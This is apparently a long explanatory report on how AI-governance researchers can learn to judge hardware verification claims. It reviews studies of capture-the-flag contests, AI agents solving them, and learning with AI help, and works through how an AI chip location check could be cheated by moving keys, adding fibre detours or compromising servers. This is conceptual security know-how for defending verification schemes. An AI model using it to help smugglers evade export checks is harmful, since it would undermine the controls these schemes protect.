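Students in the compulsory course were also especially likely to skip the thinking. The site keeps recordings of its live teaching sessions and years of online discussion, many of which show how to solve a challenge. Even without AI, some students jumped straight to the solution, so the staff removed or trimmed several videos that were "too helpful".

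As Nelson and colleagues say, the review is a report of experience, not a controlled experiment. It is good evidence that graded tasks can keep thousands of volunteers going, but weaker evidence of how much they learn. *PWN The Learning Curve* has the most interesting result. Students who had trained on the challenges took a follow-on course and found previously unknown flaws in real software. Nobody had planted those flaws, so this is a case of transfer, the use of a skill in a new setting. The result would be more informative if we knew how many students tried and found nothing.

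### What studies of CTFs have found

Švábenský and colleagues looked at what CTFs cover. Players often publish their solutions, known as *write-ups*, and the researchers downloaded 15,963 of them from CTFtime and the code-sharing site GitHub. They took 1,623 keywords from a set of university curriculum guidelines and counted how often each appeared. After adjusting for length, they got these shares:

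| Area of the guidelines | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | Cryptography, digital forensics | 27.6% |
| Connection security | Networks, attacks on web services | 19.7% |
| System security | Penetration testing, access control | 12.7% |
| Software security | Secure programming, testing | 10.0% |
| Organisational security | Risk management, incident handling | 9.9% |
| Component security | Component design, reverse engineering | 8.9% |
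| Human security | Social engineering, protecting identity | 8.2% |
| Societal security | Cybercrime, law, government policy | 3.0% |

The method is crude, since only 54% of the write-ups contained any keyword and common ones such as "log" and "class" can refer to many things. But the broad pattern is believable, and it matters for verification. Of the 55 topics in the guidelines, only "Physical interfaces and connectors" never appeared, which is unsurprising because most contests take place online. Human aspects also get little attention, even though Anderson's truck drivers mostly cheated by swapping vehicles or bribing fitters. Someone who learned security only from CTFs would be well prepared for attacks on the cryptography in an attestation report but not for a dishonest technician.

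Attack-defence contests may have a different mix of topics. In a small sample of 84 write-ups from these contests, 33% of keywords related to networks and only 17% to data security.

Cole (2022), in *Impact of Capture The Flag (CTF)-style vs. Traditional Exercises*, gave an introductory undergraduate class both kinds of exercise. The traditional ones gave step-by-step instructions, while the CTF-style ones had students work out for themselves how to reach a flag. Students found the CTF-style exercises significantly more motivating, but their marks on related exam questions did not differ significantly between the two. A teacher can reasonably choose CTFs to motivate students, but Cole's result gives no reason to expect better exam marks.

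*Capture the Flag as a Learning Tool to Improve Cybersecurity Education*, a 2025 conference paper, reports on a CTF with 83 university students from several fields. Knowledge of the material rose in every group. Practical skills and confidence also rose, except among information security students, who found the tasks too easy. The study compared groups of students with each other, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary lesson of the same length would have worked as well. The results suggest that a CTF at the right level can teach people from outside the field, which is encouraging for policy researchers.

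Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, followed 37 of the 120 students on a Singapore course that used two CTFs as homework. Of the 16 who answered a survey afterwards, 13 preferred CTFs to normal homework. But CTF scores were a poor guide to exam marks. The correlation between them was 0.31, or 0.49 with optional bonus tasks included, compared with 0.89 between the midterm test and the exam. One reason is that the games stayed open for over three weeks and at least half of the students got full marks, so the scores hardly separated strong students from weak ones.

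Another reason may be that some students shared flags. Six students solved tasks without downloading the files they needed, 11 times in total. In one pair of linked tasks, seven solutions came in after 9 to 53 seconds, although the researchers estimated that an expert would need at least 75 seconds. Three students confessed when the teachers questioned them.

None of these studies tested whether students could assess an unfamiliar system, or explain why one was safe.

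### What a flag rewards

*Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022) describes CTFs as a way to stimulate adversarial thinking, which means looking at a system as an attacker would. People from policy work often lack this habit, and CTFs are good practice for it. After a few dozen tasks, a player will probably look for the assumptions a new system relies on.

But as with the Cryptopals exercises, the player knows in advance that there is a flaw. Unlike someone assessing a verification claim, the player can also count on a target that won't change and a task that somebody has already solved in a reasonable time. After ten hours of failure, the player can be sure they have missed something, but an assessor can't rule out that there is nothing to find.

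How much a failed search reveals depends on who did the searching. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that an enclosure for AI chips has a serious flaw. The assessor hires a team that finds such flaws 30% of the time when they exist, and the team finds nothing. The chance of a flaw is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%,

so the search has hardly changed anything. If the team finds 90% of such flaws, the chance falls to about 9%. In a CTF it stays at 100% however good the team is. A team's contest results might help an assessor guess whether its success rate is nearer 30% or 90%, but only for the kinds of flaw that organisers plant.

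Real systems also have owners who can respond. A chip company may fix the flaw next month, and a treaty inspector may come back with a different test.

Attack-defence contests are closer to the assessor's job because each team has to protect something. A team loses points if it repairs a flaw by switching the service off, just as an AI chip that shuts down too readily annoys its owner. But teams don't have to argue that the repaired service is secure. If it survives for eight hours, the team only knows that its opponents didn't break it in that time.

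### What AI agents can solve

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour university contest with 95 participants and 17 new tasks that no AI model could have seen in training. They gave the same tasks to four AI agents, each tested with three of Anthropic's Claude models. The best combination of agent and model solved 12 tasks in about four hours and would have come second. It cost just under $100, or about $8 per task solved.

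The agent's developers then retried the five tasks it had failed, with a person watching and giving occasional hints. They solved two more, which would have put them first, but the comparison with the human teams isn't fair because the developers already knew where the agent had gone wrong. On one task, the agent had spent its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a screen, on a machine that had none. The person recognised the dead end, which is a useful skill for an assessor too, and told the agent to stop and read the code.

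The models in that contest are now well behind the best available. Macaulay and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, describe the position in mid-2026. They combined published test results with observations of contests in the 2025–26 season, discussions in public forums and three interviews. In simplified form, they found:

| Category | Agents reliably solve | Still resisted agents in mid-2026 |
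|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Known attacks on weak RSA keys, simple misuse of AES | Advanced lattice and elliptic-curve problems, new mathematics |
| Websites | Common flaws, such as slipping commands into a database query | Flaws in one application's own logic, attacks that depend on exact timing |
| Programs | Most memory-corruption tasks, attacks on web browsers | The hardest attacks on the core of an operating system |

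Nearly all the cryptography exercises that a beginner would do fall in the middle column.

The last column is already out of date. In July 2026, the same month as Macaulay and colleagues' study, Anthropic published its model's attack on the lattice-based scheme HAWK, for which there was no write-up to copy. Macaulay and colleagues say that models recombine patterns from their training data and can't produce truly new mathematics, but they also warn that the boundary is moving and that its direction matters more than its exact position.

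At another contest, Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of the 30 tasks. The other three were a file of about eight gigabytes that the tools couldn't take in, a game on a physical console, and a task that required players to talk the organisers into something. These were hard because the agent couldn't access the problem, not because they needed deeper reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for designers of tamper-resistant enclosures, since an agent can't physically drill into a metal box, although it could still guide a person who can.

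It is easy to underestimate how many of these tasks AI can solve. Before a university contest for beginners, the organisers told the Warwick team that AI wasn't much help and that they needed no policy on it. The team later ran an agent on the tasks as an experiment, and it solved 20 of them in under ten minutes.

Cheap agents also affect verification claims. An assessor who used to write "this attack would take a skilled specialist a week" now has to ask whether an agent could do the software part for a few dollars. Physical access and equipment are as hard to get as before, but expertise is no longer as scarce as assumed in many older threat models.

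### Contest organisers have a verification problem too

A correct flag doesn't show who or what solved the challenge. Organisers who want to reward human skill therefore have to use evidence about the result to check how players reached it, while some players try to cheat. AI inspectors face a similar difficulty, because a proof of a model's score doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

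The organisers of RitzSec, an online contest, allowed limited AI use but banned solving tasks entirely with AI. Macaulay and colleagues report that the organisers later excluded about a hundred teams. The organisers required write-ups from teams that could win prizes and interviewed the top teams about the hardest tasks. They also looked for invented flags, which models often submit and people almost never do. Unusually fast solutions prompted a closer look but were not enough for a ban. This is a sensible way to combine weak evidence, similar to using chip location checks as leads for physical inspections.

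In-person finals can be stricter. The UK Cyber Team gave players locked-down laptops that blocked even copy and paste. One player still reached an AI feature through a search page, and the organisers caught it by inspecting network traffic. This is a reason to doubt that a single control can seal off a data centre.

Another approach is to allow AI and require records of its use. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a CSAW contest in which teams had to submit their AI conversations or complete agent logs. A correct flag scored nothing unless these records showed how the team found it. In the 2025 standard contest, 17 teams that steered the AI by hand solved 2.7 of the 16 tasks on average. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three that combined both methods averaged 7.7. With so few teams in the last two groups, differences in skill could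 explain much of the gap.

### What players lose and gain

Macaulay and colleagues interviewed three experienced people, whom they identify by pseudonyms. Elmer, who competes in cryptography at national-team level, is happy to use AI to look things up but thinks that agents ruin contests. At an event for younger players, Elmer saw organisers provide a model that could explain ideas but not solve tasks. Many teams tried to get answers out of it, failed, and gave up without attempting the tasks themselves.

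Jammy had meant to learn cryptography but found that the model could do it all, so learning it seemed unnecessary. Hani, who designs tasks, compares banning AI to banning calculators, but worries that younger players skip the dull hours in which people build understanding. Three volunteers can't represent a community, and one of them had seen an outline of the study's argument in advance.

The Warwick researchers disagree about how much weight to give each side. Some stress that when a model solves an RSA task before the beginner understands the weakness, the beginner gets the flag and learns almost nothing. Others point to newcomers who would otherwise have given up. One player faced a program that would run only code made up of printable characters. The assistant identified this as a known type of restriction and explained what kind of encoding gets around it. The player could then carry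 on without having been given the flag.

Schneider and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think the race to solve tasks quickly will favour whoever spends most on AI, and that players will learn far less than they did by trying the tasks themselves. They have also seen players publish fewer write-ups, from 11 for ENOFLAG's own contest in 2019 to one in 2025. Beginners are losing a free source of explanations, although they can now ask an AI model instead.

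Tang and colleagues have better evidence of what players do under pressure, because they recorded 2,299 messages between 38 participants and an AI assistant. Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work by trial and error with the assistant, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole task and ask for a solution. Many players simply carried text between the AI and the computer. Players rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested, and typically came back with the output within 23 seconds.

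Some of the weakest players pasted the same task into the AI again and again. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' attempts overall. Another player came second among those with no experience by asking many questions about how things worked and using the answers in later tasks. That is only one person, and Tang and colleagues didn't test what anybody could do afterwards without the AI.

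### What controlled studies say about learning with AI

Controlled studies from other subjects did include such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several of them, and the results are mixed:

- Shen and Tamkin asked professional software engineers to learn a new programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster.
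- Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people in total. AI help improved performance while it was available but made people worse afterwards, by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions and not hints.
- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised study of 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost the benefit once it was gone.

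All three studies point to a difference between asking the AI for an explanation and asking it for an answer. But the participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask for explanations may be more curious or more capable to begin with, so how they used the AI might not have caused the difference.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) avoids part of this problem by randomly varying how much AI help cost during a set of logic puzzles. People without AI improved most, by 1.95 points on the study's measure, compared with 1.66 for those offered expensive help and 1.32 for those offered cheap help. The difference between the first and last groups is only weakly significant, so it is tentative evidence that easy access reduces learning.

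The closest parallel to CTFs is competitive programming. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) searched programmers' practice records for a pattern linked to AI use. Ordinary users with a stronger pattern improved more slowly, but this association did not appear among those who had reached elite contests. Yao suggests that contests that forbid AI tend to admit people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. Either kind of person could produce the same AI-assisted solution, so only a test without AI can tell them apart.

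MIT's secure hardware course has added something like this, a cumulative exam taken in class. But the exam counts for only a tenth of the grade, and nearly all of the grade still depends on labs that AI can help with. Students would have a stronger reason to understand their own attacks if the exam counted for more.

### Explaining an idea or giving the answer

The line between an explanation and an answer isn't always clear. In the OpenSSH task, Macaulay and colleagues say an assistant identified how the password was disguised, explained why combining the text with its own length recovers it, and named the usual way to do so. They say the AI didn't replace the work, which seems generous, because the player had little left to do except run the code. A player who had already found the XOR instruction and asked only what XOR does would still have done most of the exercise themselves.

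How much AI help is too much depends on what the learner wants to practise. A policy researcher who will never write attacks for a living loses little by letting AI write the Python. But they should still practise spotting the assumptions a system depends on, so they should write down a guess about the weakness before asking for help. If the guess is wrong, the AI's explanation will at least correct a specific mistake.

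Explanations can be wrong too. In another task, players had to reconstruct a ship's route from tracking records, and an assistant gave a confident explanation that didn't match the coordinates. The player found the error only by calculating the distances by hand. Macaulay and colleagues call this the most instructive part of the task. A researcher who asks a model whether an attestation scheme is secure needs to check the answer the same way, by finding the step the conclusion depends on and working through it.

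AI can also supply an exercise that CTFs leave out. A learner can ask a model for ten short programs or protocol descriptions, only some with a serious flaw, and have the answers withheld until the end. For each one, the learner has to say whether there is a flaw, how sure they are, and what an attacker would need. Because some have no serious flaw, the learner can't succeed by calling everything insecure. The model may accidentally put a flaw in a program meant to be safe, but a learner who finds it and can prove it has done more than the exercise required.

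## Which routes build judgment about verification claims, and which build only vocabulary?

No published study seems to have tested whether AI governance researchers can find the assumption a verification claim rests on, so no one has directly measured whether textbooks, laboratory courses or policy papers improve this skill. The nearest evidence is about related skills in computing students, such as understanding security concepts and thinking like an attacker.

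### What tests of students show

Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020) built two multiple-choice tests of security understanding, which they describe in *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*. They wanted new tests because well-known professional certificates such as CISSP mostly test information rather than concepts, a distinction close to the one between vocabulary and judgment.

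Over several rounds of consultation, 36 experts settled on five skills to test: identifying vulnerabilities, identifying attacks, devising a defence, identifying the security goals, and identifying likely targets and attackers. These overlap with the first two of the four test questions, on the assumption and the attacker. None directly covers the other two, on what an attack costs and what still holds afterwards, so even a perfect score would leave half of the judgment untested.

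In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (2021), Poulsen, Herman and colleagues gave the easier test to 354 students at 29 colleges. Most were computer science students in the second half of their degrees. The published results for each question imply an average score of about 11 out of 25, compared with 5 from guessing.

One question closely resembles a verification problem. Bob receives an order for shares with Alice's digital signature. The shares collapse, and Alice denies signing the order, pointing out that Charlie has been caught forging her signature. Students had to choose the most likely way Charlie did it. The best answer, chosen by only 34%, is that Alice gave him her private key, since she now has a good reason to disown the order. Slightly more students thought Charlie had copied the signature from an older order, which can't work because a signature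 is valid only for the message it was made for.

An AI developer who takes the key out of its own chip is in much the same position as Alice. Most of these students missed this possibility even though it was one of the five options they were given, so we shouldn't count on people with less training to think of it unprompted. People from policy work may be better at spotting motives, but nobody seems to have tested this.

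The students also did badly on other relevant questions. On two questions about replayed messages, 47% and 32% of answers were correct, and on one about protocols, 25% were. Because the students didn't take the test before their courses, the results don't show how much the courses taught them.

### Can people learn to think like an attacker?

Some security experts have wondered whether this ability is innate. Studies of beginners suggest that most people have some of it but use it unevenly.

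Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, studied an introductory programming course at Brown University. Students had to find weaknesses in systems far beyond what they could build. When asked to fool a plagiarism detector, for example, some replaced letters with symbols that look the same to a person but not to a computer. In an exercise on recommendation systems, 22 of the 25 sampled answers made a useful point about the people affected, hidden assumptions or unintended uses.

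The students were much less likely to connect one exercise with another. In two later exercises, only 2 of 49 sampled answers referred to earlier material. The students may have failed to transfer what they had learned, but nobody had asked them to refer to earlier work. More of them tried odd characters in a later exercise on people's names, so some may have reused the idea without mentioning it.

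Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, watched 15 undergraduates spend an hour protecting a computer game against cheats. The game gives players a passcode that stores their progress, so a player who can forge one can skip levels. Only two of the students had taken a security-related course, yet the group considered threats and designed defences, though their thinking was often incomplete and inconsistent. Some realised that a cheat might be able to read the program that makes the passcodes. An inspector faces the same problem when the inspection device sits in an AI developer's building. The students had been told to expect cheats, so the study doesn't show what they would have noticed without the warning.

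Short lessons in game theory may help. Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, found that two hours of basic instruction significantly improved students' ability to anticipate what other people would do. This is encouraging because many policy researchers already know some game theory, but anticipating that a company will cheat is easier than working out how it would do so.

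A checklist can narrow people's attention. STRIDE, a popular one, covers six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compared software engineering classes at Purdue University. Students who learned only STRIDE tended to examine each component separately and neglect threats that come from how the components interact. A later class that also had a lecture on systems thinking found threats both in individual components and in their interactions. However, the teacher had also introduced new software and asked for fuller explanations, so the lecture may not explain all of the difference.

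This weakness matters for verification because a system can fail even when every component passes its own check. In a chip location check, the chip may be in another country even though the signature is unforgeable, the server is secure and the clock is accurate.

*The Security Mindset*, an interview study, divides the skill into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether a flaw matters in its wider context. CTFs and laboratory exercises give a lot of practice in investigating. Assessing a verification claim requires more evaluating, and most exercises stop before that step.

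### A chip that proves where it is

The location check is a good example for comparing the routes because it needs little mathematics. Suppose a company has permission to use an AI chip near Kuala Lumpur but not in China. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the server receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. The company claims this proves the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore.

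Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so in 5 milliseconds each way the signal can have gone at most 1,000 kilometres. In general,

*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *s*)/2,

where *d* is the distance, *v* the signal's speed, *T* the total delay and *s* the time spent signing. The figure of 1,000 kilometres takes *s* as zero, which is the cautious choice.

It is less cautious about *v*. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so someone with a chain of radio links could be up to 1,500 kilometres away. The reply still rules out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A careful inspector would use the higher speed anyway, because the company chooses the route.

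Network delay makes the limit much looser. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore. If the cable takes a 450-kilometre route, the signal spends 4.5 milliseconds travelling there and back. Network equipment adds 3.5 milliseconds and signing adds 2, so an honest chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, which proves only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. If congestion adds another 15 milliseconds, the limit grows to 2,500 kilometres and no longer rules out the mainland. The inspector can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. But if every reply is slow, the inspector can't tell whether the chip is far away or the network is slow.

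Assuming a more typical speed would give a shorter distance, but a faster line could make that estimate wrong, whereas a limit based on the speed of light would still hold. If ordinary internet traffic covers 100 kilometres per millisecond, a reply after 25 milliseconds suggests a distance of 1,250 kilometres, which looks safe. But a chip on the mainland 2,200 kilometres away could reply over a direct fibre line in 22 milliseconds, plus the time for signing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that cheats could use spare fibre in this way to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

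Subtracting the signing time can also make the distance limit too low. If the inspector knows that the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign, the limit falls from 1,000 to 800 kilometres. But a faster device with the same key might sign in 0.1 milliseconds and could be 990 kilometres away.

The key and the chip may be in different places, which is a more serious problem than any of these. If the company moves the key to a small box near Kuala Lumpur and ships the chip to Shenzhen, the box still replies within 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic is still correct, but the claim about the chip's location is false.

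The company can't get the same result by leaving the key in the chip and having the box forward each challenge to Shenzhen. The round trip would add at least 13 milliseconds, even by radio, and the inspector is timing the reply. The relay trick from Anderson's story about the MiGs therefore fails here. A reader who has learned that relays defeat challenges could easily get this wrong.

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that affect the order in which its parts finish a task. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, this identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time with the better of two runs. There would be no key to steal, but security would depend on two new assumptions, that nobody can imitate the chip or run the task faster. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A cheat who made it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for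 a signal in fibre to travel an extra 2,900 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel recognise the timing problem and say the method needs much more testing.

Even a perfect location check would leave gaps. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it can't track a chip during shipping or storage, because it only works when the chip is switched on and connected. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in China could be using a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

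If the key is no longer reliable, an inspector can visit, but visits can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment runs. They could also require a signed reply from a chip while standing beside it, although a hidden box with a stolen key might produce that reply too.

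Another option is to ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. One study found that data centres already replace about nine of every 2,000 such chips a year because of faults, so removing a few more shouldn't cause much disruption. The embassy would still need staff who can recognise a copy.

### What each route would lead a person to notice

Someone who had read only **textbook cases** would probably find the main weakness, because the tachograph sensor that drivers moved from the gearbox to a box of electromagnets closely resembles a key moved from a chip to a box in Kuala Lumpur. They would also ask who profits from smuggling and what inspectors do when a chip stops replying. But they might wrongly object that a relay would work, and would have little idea what it costs to extract a key from a modern chip.

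**Cryptography** teaches exactly what the signature establishes. A good student would see that the fresh random number prevents replays and that the claim depends on the key staying secret. They could also say which stored replies are still good evidence after a theft. But a student who never looks beyond the security game may call the system secure. The question about Alice's signature suggests this mistake is common.

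After **side-channel labs**, a student would look at how the chip uses its key. The location check makes the chip sign on request, so an owner who can imitate the server in Singapore can record as many power traces as they need. The chip should therefore check who is asking and limit how often it replies. The student would also distrust a monitor that turns delays into distances without testing what else affects the delays, but would be less likely to ask about customs records or inspections.

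**Fault-injection labs** draw students' attention to what it costs to steal each key. Suppose, using invented figures, that every chip has its own key and that each attack after the first takes a technician a week and costs $5,000. Stealing the keys from 1,000 chips would take about 20 person-years and $5 million, a sixth of the $30 million the chips would cost at $30,000 each. A profitable smuggling business might accept that. A student who has only attacked training boards can't supply the real figures, but would know to ask for them.

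A CTF player would quickly look for a way to cheat. They would try replaying an old answer, find that it fails, and move on to attacking the software on the chip and the server. This could be productive, since someone who takes over a trusted server can falsify the timings directly, as Avellar and Grunewald note. The player may be less interested in whether an attack is worthwhile for a smuggler, because a CTF awards the same points either way.

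Someone who had read only **governance papers** would know the most about the proposal. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They describe detours, fast private lines and compromised servers as ways to cheat. They say manufacturers must store the keys securely, but they don't list a stolen key among the ways to evade the check. Someone who relied on their account could explain the system well but miss the attack that Tee and Happel start from. Reading both papers would fix this gap, but it wouldn't help much with the next proposal unless the reader learned to ask about stolen keys there too.

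The table shows how likely each route is to lead to a good answer. Entries marked S have some support from a study, and those marked R rest only on reasoning about what the route teaches.

| Trained only by | Which assumption? | Who could break it? | At what cost? | What still holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook cases | Likely (R) | Likely (R) | Unlikely (R) | Likely (R) |
| Cryptography | Uncertain (S) | Uncertain (R) | Only for attacks on the mathematics (R) | Likely for stored replies (R) |
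| Side-channel labs | Likely for leaks (R) | Likely (R) | Partly, in number of measurements (R) | Unlikely (R) |
| Fault-injection labs | Likely for physical attacks (R) | Likely (R) | Partly, for small chips (R) | Uncertain (R) |
| CTFs | Likely for software (S) | Uncertain (R) | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely (R) |
| Governance papers | Only if the paper names it (R) | Likely in general terms (R) | More for the inspector than the cheat (R) | Likely (R) |

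Only two of the 24 entries have any support from studies, and that support is weak. The cryptography entry relies on the question about Alice, which tested students from general security courses. The CTF entry relies on the pwn.college students who later found previously unknown flaws in real software, but nobody knows how many of their classmates found none.

The table still suggests that textbook cases probably build the most judgment for someone who takes only one route, and that cryptography corrects some of the mistakes those cases encourage. It also suggests that the hardware labs are the best preparation for questions about cost, though only in a narrow area, and that governance papers mostly build vocabulary unless readers analyze the claims themselves. A textbook or lab also mostly builds vocabulary if the learner copies the answers.

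### Should generalists leave judgment to specialists?

Learners can't get a good answer on cost from any of these routes, and many people would say that generalists shouldn't try to give one. On this view, generalists should learn enough to ask good questions and leave the judgment to people who attack chips or design networks for a living.

Judging the location check requires knowledge of networks, cryptography, chip security and smuggling, and hardly anyone is an expert in all four. 80,000 Hours says that the most needed hardware expertise takes years to acquire. If computer science students average 11 out of 25 on a basic test, a policy researcher is unlikely to overtake a specialist after a few months of evening study. A little knowledge can even do harm, for example if an official rejects a sound check because of a relay attack that the clock already prevents.

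Researchers in the field also combine their expertise. O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop of specialists, and the paper by Harack and colleagues has 27 authors from many disciplines. A generalist who summarises such work accurately may do more good than one who tries to improve on it.

But somebody has to choose the specialists, and credentials don't help much. Sherman and colleagues know of no scientific study of what the main professional security exams measure. Many employers told them they wanted a test to use in hiring, but the two concept tests aren't designed or validated for that. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment* (Herman, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that the harder test is reliable for students who have taken several security courses. Even so, a high score wouldn't show that someone knows how to extract a key from an AI chip.

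The generalist also has to decide which kind of specialist to ask. A network engineer could correctly say that a reply within 10 milliseconds can't have come from the Chinese mainland, but a hardware engineer could point out that the chip might be there anyway. Someone who asked only the network engineer could wrongly conclude that the chip is outside the mainland.

Specialists also disagree in ways that are easy to miss. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of delay-based location checks as "high" and limit their survey to methods that could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method "relatively low precision" and gives a timescale of two to four years. The ratings of effectiveness and precision may be compatible, because a check that is wrong by several hundred kilometres can still distinguish Malaysia from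 the Chinese mainland. The timescales are harder to reconcile. The difference may depend on whether existing chips are secure enough, and according to the 2025 report, some of their protections probably aren't.

A generalist who can't see which of these differences matters will tend to choose the more confident source or the more recent one. It is better to ask both specialists the same narrow question and specify the attacker: "If the owner has this chip in a laboratory for a year, could a different device answer in its place?" If they still disagree, the generalist can ask what evidence would change their minds.

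Some simple arithmetic shows how often this might come up. Suppose two specialists each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 32% of the time, so the generalist will have to deal with a conflict on nearly one question in three. When they agree, they will be right with probability

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%.

That is reassuring only if their mistakes are independent. If both usually work for cloud companies and assume that the owner of the machine is honest, they may agree and both be wrong. The generalist can't tell this from their agreement, so has to ask about their assumptions.

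Generalists should usually rely on specialists to estimate the cost of an attack, and often to judge who could carry it out. They should be able to find a verification claim's main assumption themselves, because they need it to choose the right specialist. They should also work out what still holds if that assumption fails, since this often depends on inspections, treaties and records that a hardware engineer knows little about.

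### How to measure your own judgment

A learner can find out how good their judgment is by making predictions about a published claim before reading what its critics say. The method is cheap and can be used with any of the routes:

1. Choose a proposal that somebody has since attacked or reviewed in detail, and read only the proposal.
2. Write down answers to the four test questions.
3. Turn these answers into statements that the critique could confirm or contradict, and give each one a probability.
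4. Read the critique and score the predictions.

In a similar exercise, students in a security course at the University of California, Irvine, must write a response of about 400 words to each required paper before class, including the paper's weaknesses (*Readings*). Adding probabilities to these responses makes it harder to misremember a vague suspicion as a correct prediction.

The usual score for each prediction is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the statement proved correct and 0 if it didn't. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are four invented predictions about an invented critique of a location check:

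| Prediction | Probability | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner could extract the key | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra delay could hide where a chip is | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Relaying the challenge to a distant chip would work | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Checking serial numbers would reveal a missing chip | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | **0.325** |

This learner found the main weakness but scored worse than someone who said 50% every time. Most of the error came from being 90% sure about the serial numbers. At 60%, that prediction would have scored 0.36 and the average would have been 0.21. The learner should go back to the cases on seals and inspections, and work through the timing of a relay again.

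A fifth prediction might have been that extracting the key costs less than $10,000. If the critique gives no figure, the learner should leave that prediction out of the average and ask a specialist. Many predictions about cost will be left out for this reason, so the score will reflect the other three questions more than cost.

Four predictions are far too few to measure anybody's ability. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.16, but individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.24. For the gap between 0.16 and 0.25 to be twice the typical error in the average, the learner needs *n* predictions, where

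2 × 0.24/√*n* = 0.09, so *n* ≈ 28.

About 30 predictions from eight or ten proposals would therefore give a rough idea. Predictions about the same proposal may succeed or fail together, so adding more proposals is better than adding more predictions about each one.

A learner can also get a good Brier score without much judgment. If nine critiques in ten mention stolen keys, someone who predicts this with 90% confidence every time will average 0.09. The learner should compare their score with that of such a fixed rule, and include some proposals that survived serious attempts to break them. Counting the objections they didn't think of also helps, because someone who correctly predicts two of a critic's five objections may have an excellent score despite missing the other three.

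Another person should decide whether each prediction came true, because it is easy to grade oneself generously. Precise wording helps them judge consistently. Young and Krishnamurthi had to merge several categories in their marking scheme because they couldn't reliably agree on how to classify open-ended answers. The learner should also write down a reason for each prediction, because a correct prediction made for the wrong reason is unlikely to help with the next proposal. Most students struggled when Sherman and colleagues asked them to explain their answers.

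The score measures agreement with the critics, who may be wrong. Demonstrated attacks are the best material because nobody has to take the critic's word for them. Unbuilt proposals, including most of those for AI treaties, usually have only written critiques, and the learner may sometimes be right to disagree with them.

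## How could the study be arranged in 50, 200 or 600 hours?

Scoring 30 predictions takes eight or ten proposals, more than most people can analyse while still learning security. Somebody with 50 hours for the whole subject has to leave most of it out, and even 600 hours is only 15 weeks of full-time work. Nobody has run a trial comparing ways to spend that time, so the three plans below are suggestions based on what each route teaches and how long it seems to take.

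### What the routes cost in time and money

Most of the good material is free, so the main constraint is time, and providers' estimates of study time are unreliable. Coursera estimates 20 hours for *Cryptography I*, a Stanford course by Dan Boneh. In Coursera's *Learner Reviews & Feedback for Cryptography I by Stanford University*, one learner reports needing about 50. Another advises setting aside 10 to 15 hours a week, which comes to 60 to 90 hours over the six weeks of lectures.

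Graz University of Technology offers one of its courses on two platforms, which give very different time estimates. iMooX's *Physical and Advanced Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) lists ten hours. edX's *Side Channel Security* pairs the course with another and lists five months for both at three to four hours a week, or 65 to 87 hours in total. If the two edX courses are equally long, the edX estimate for this one is three or four times the iMooX estimate, though the edX version may include more work.

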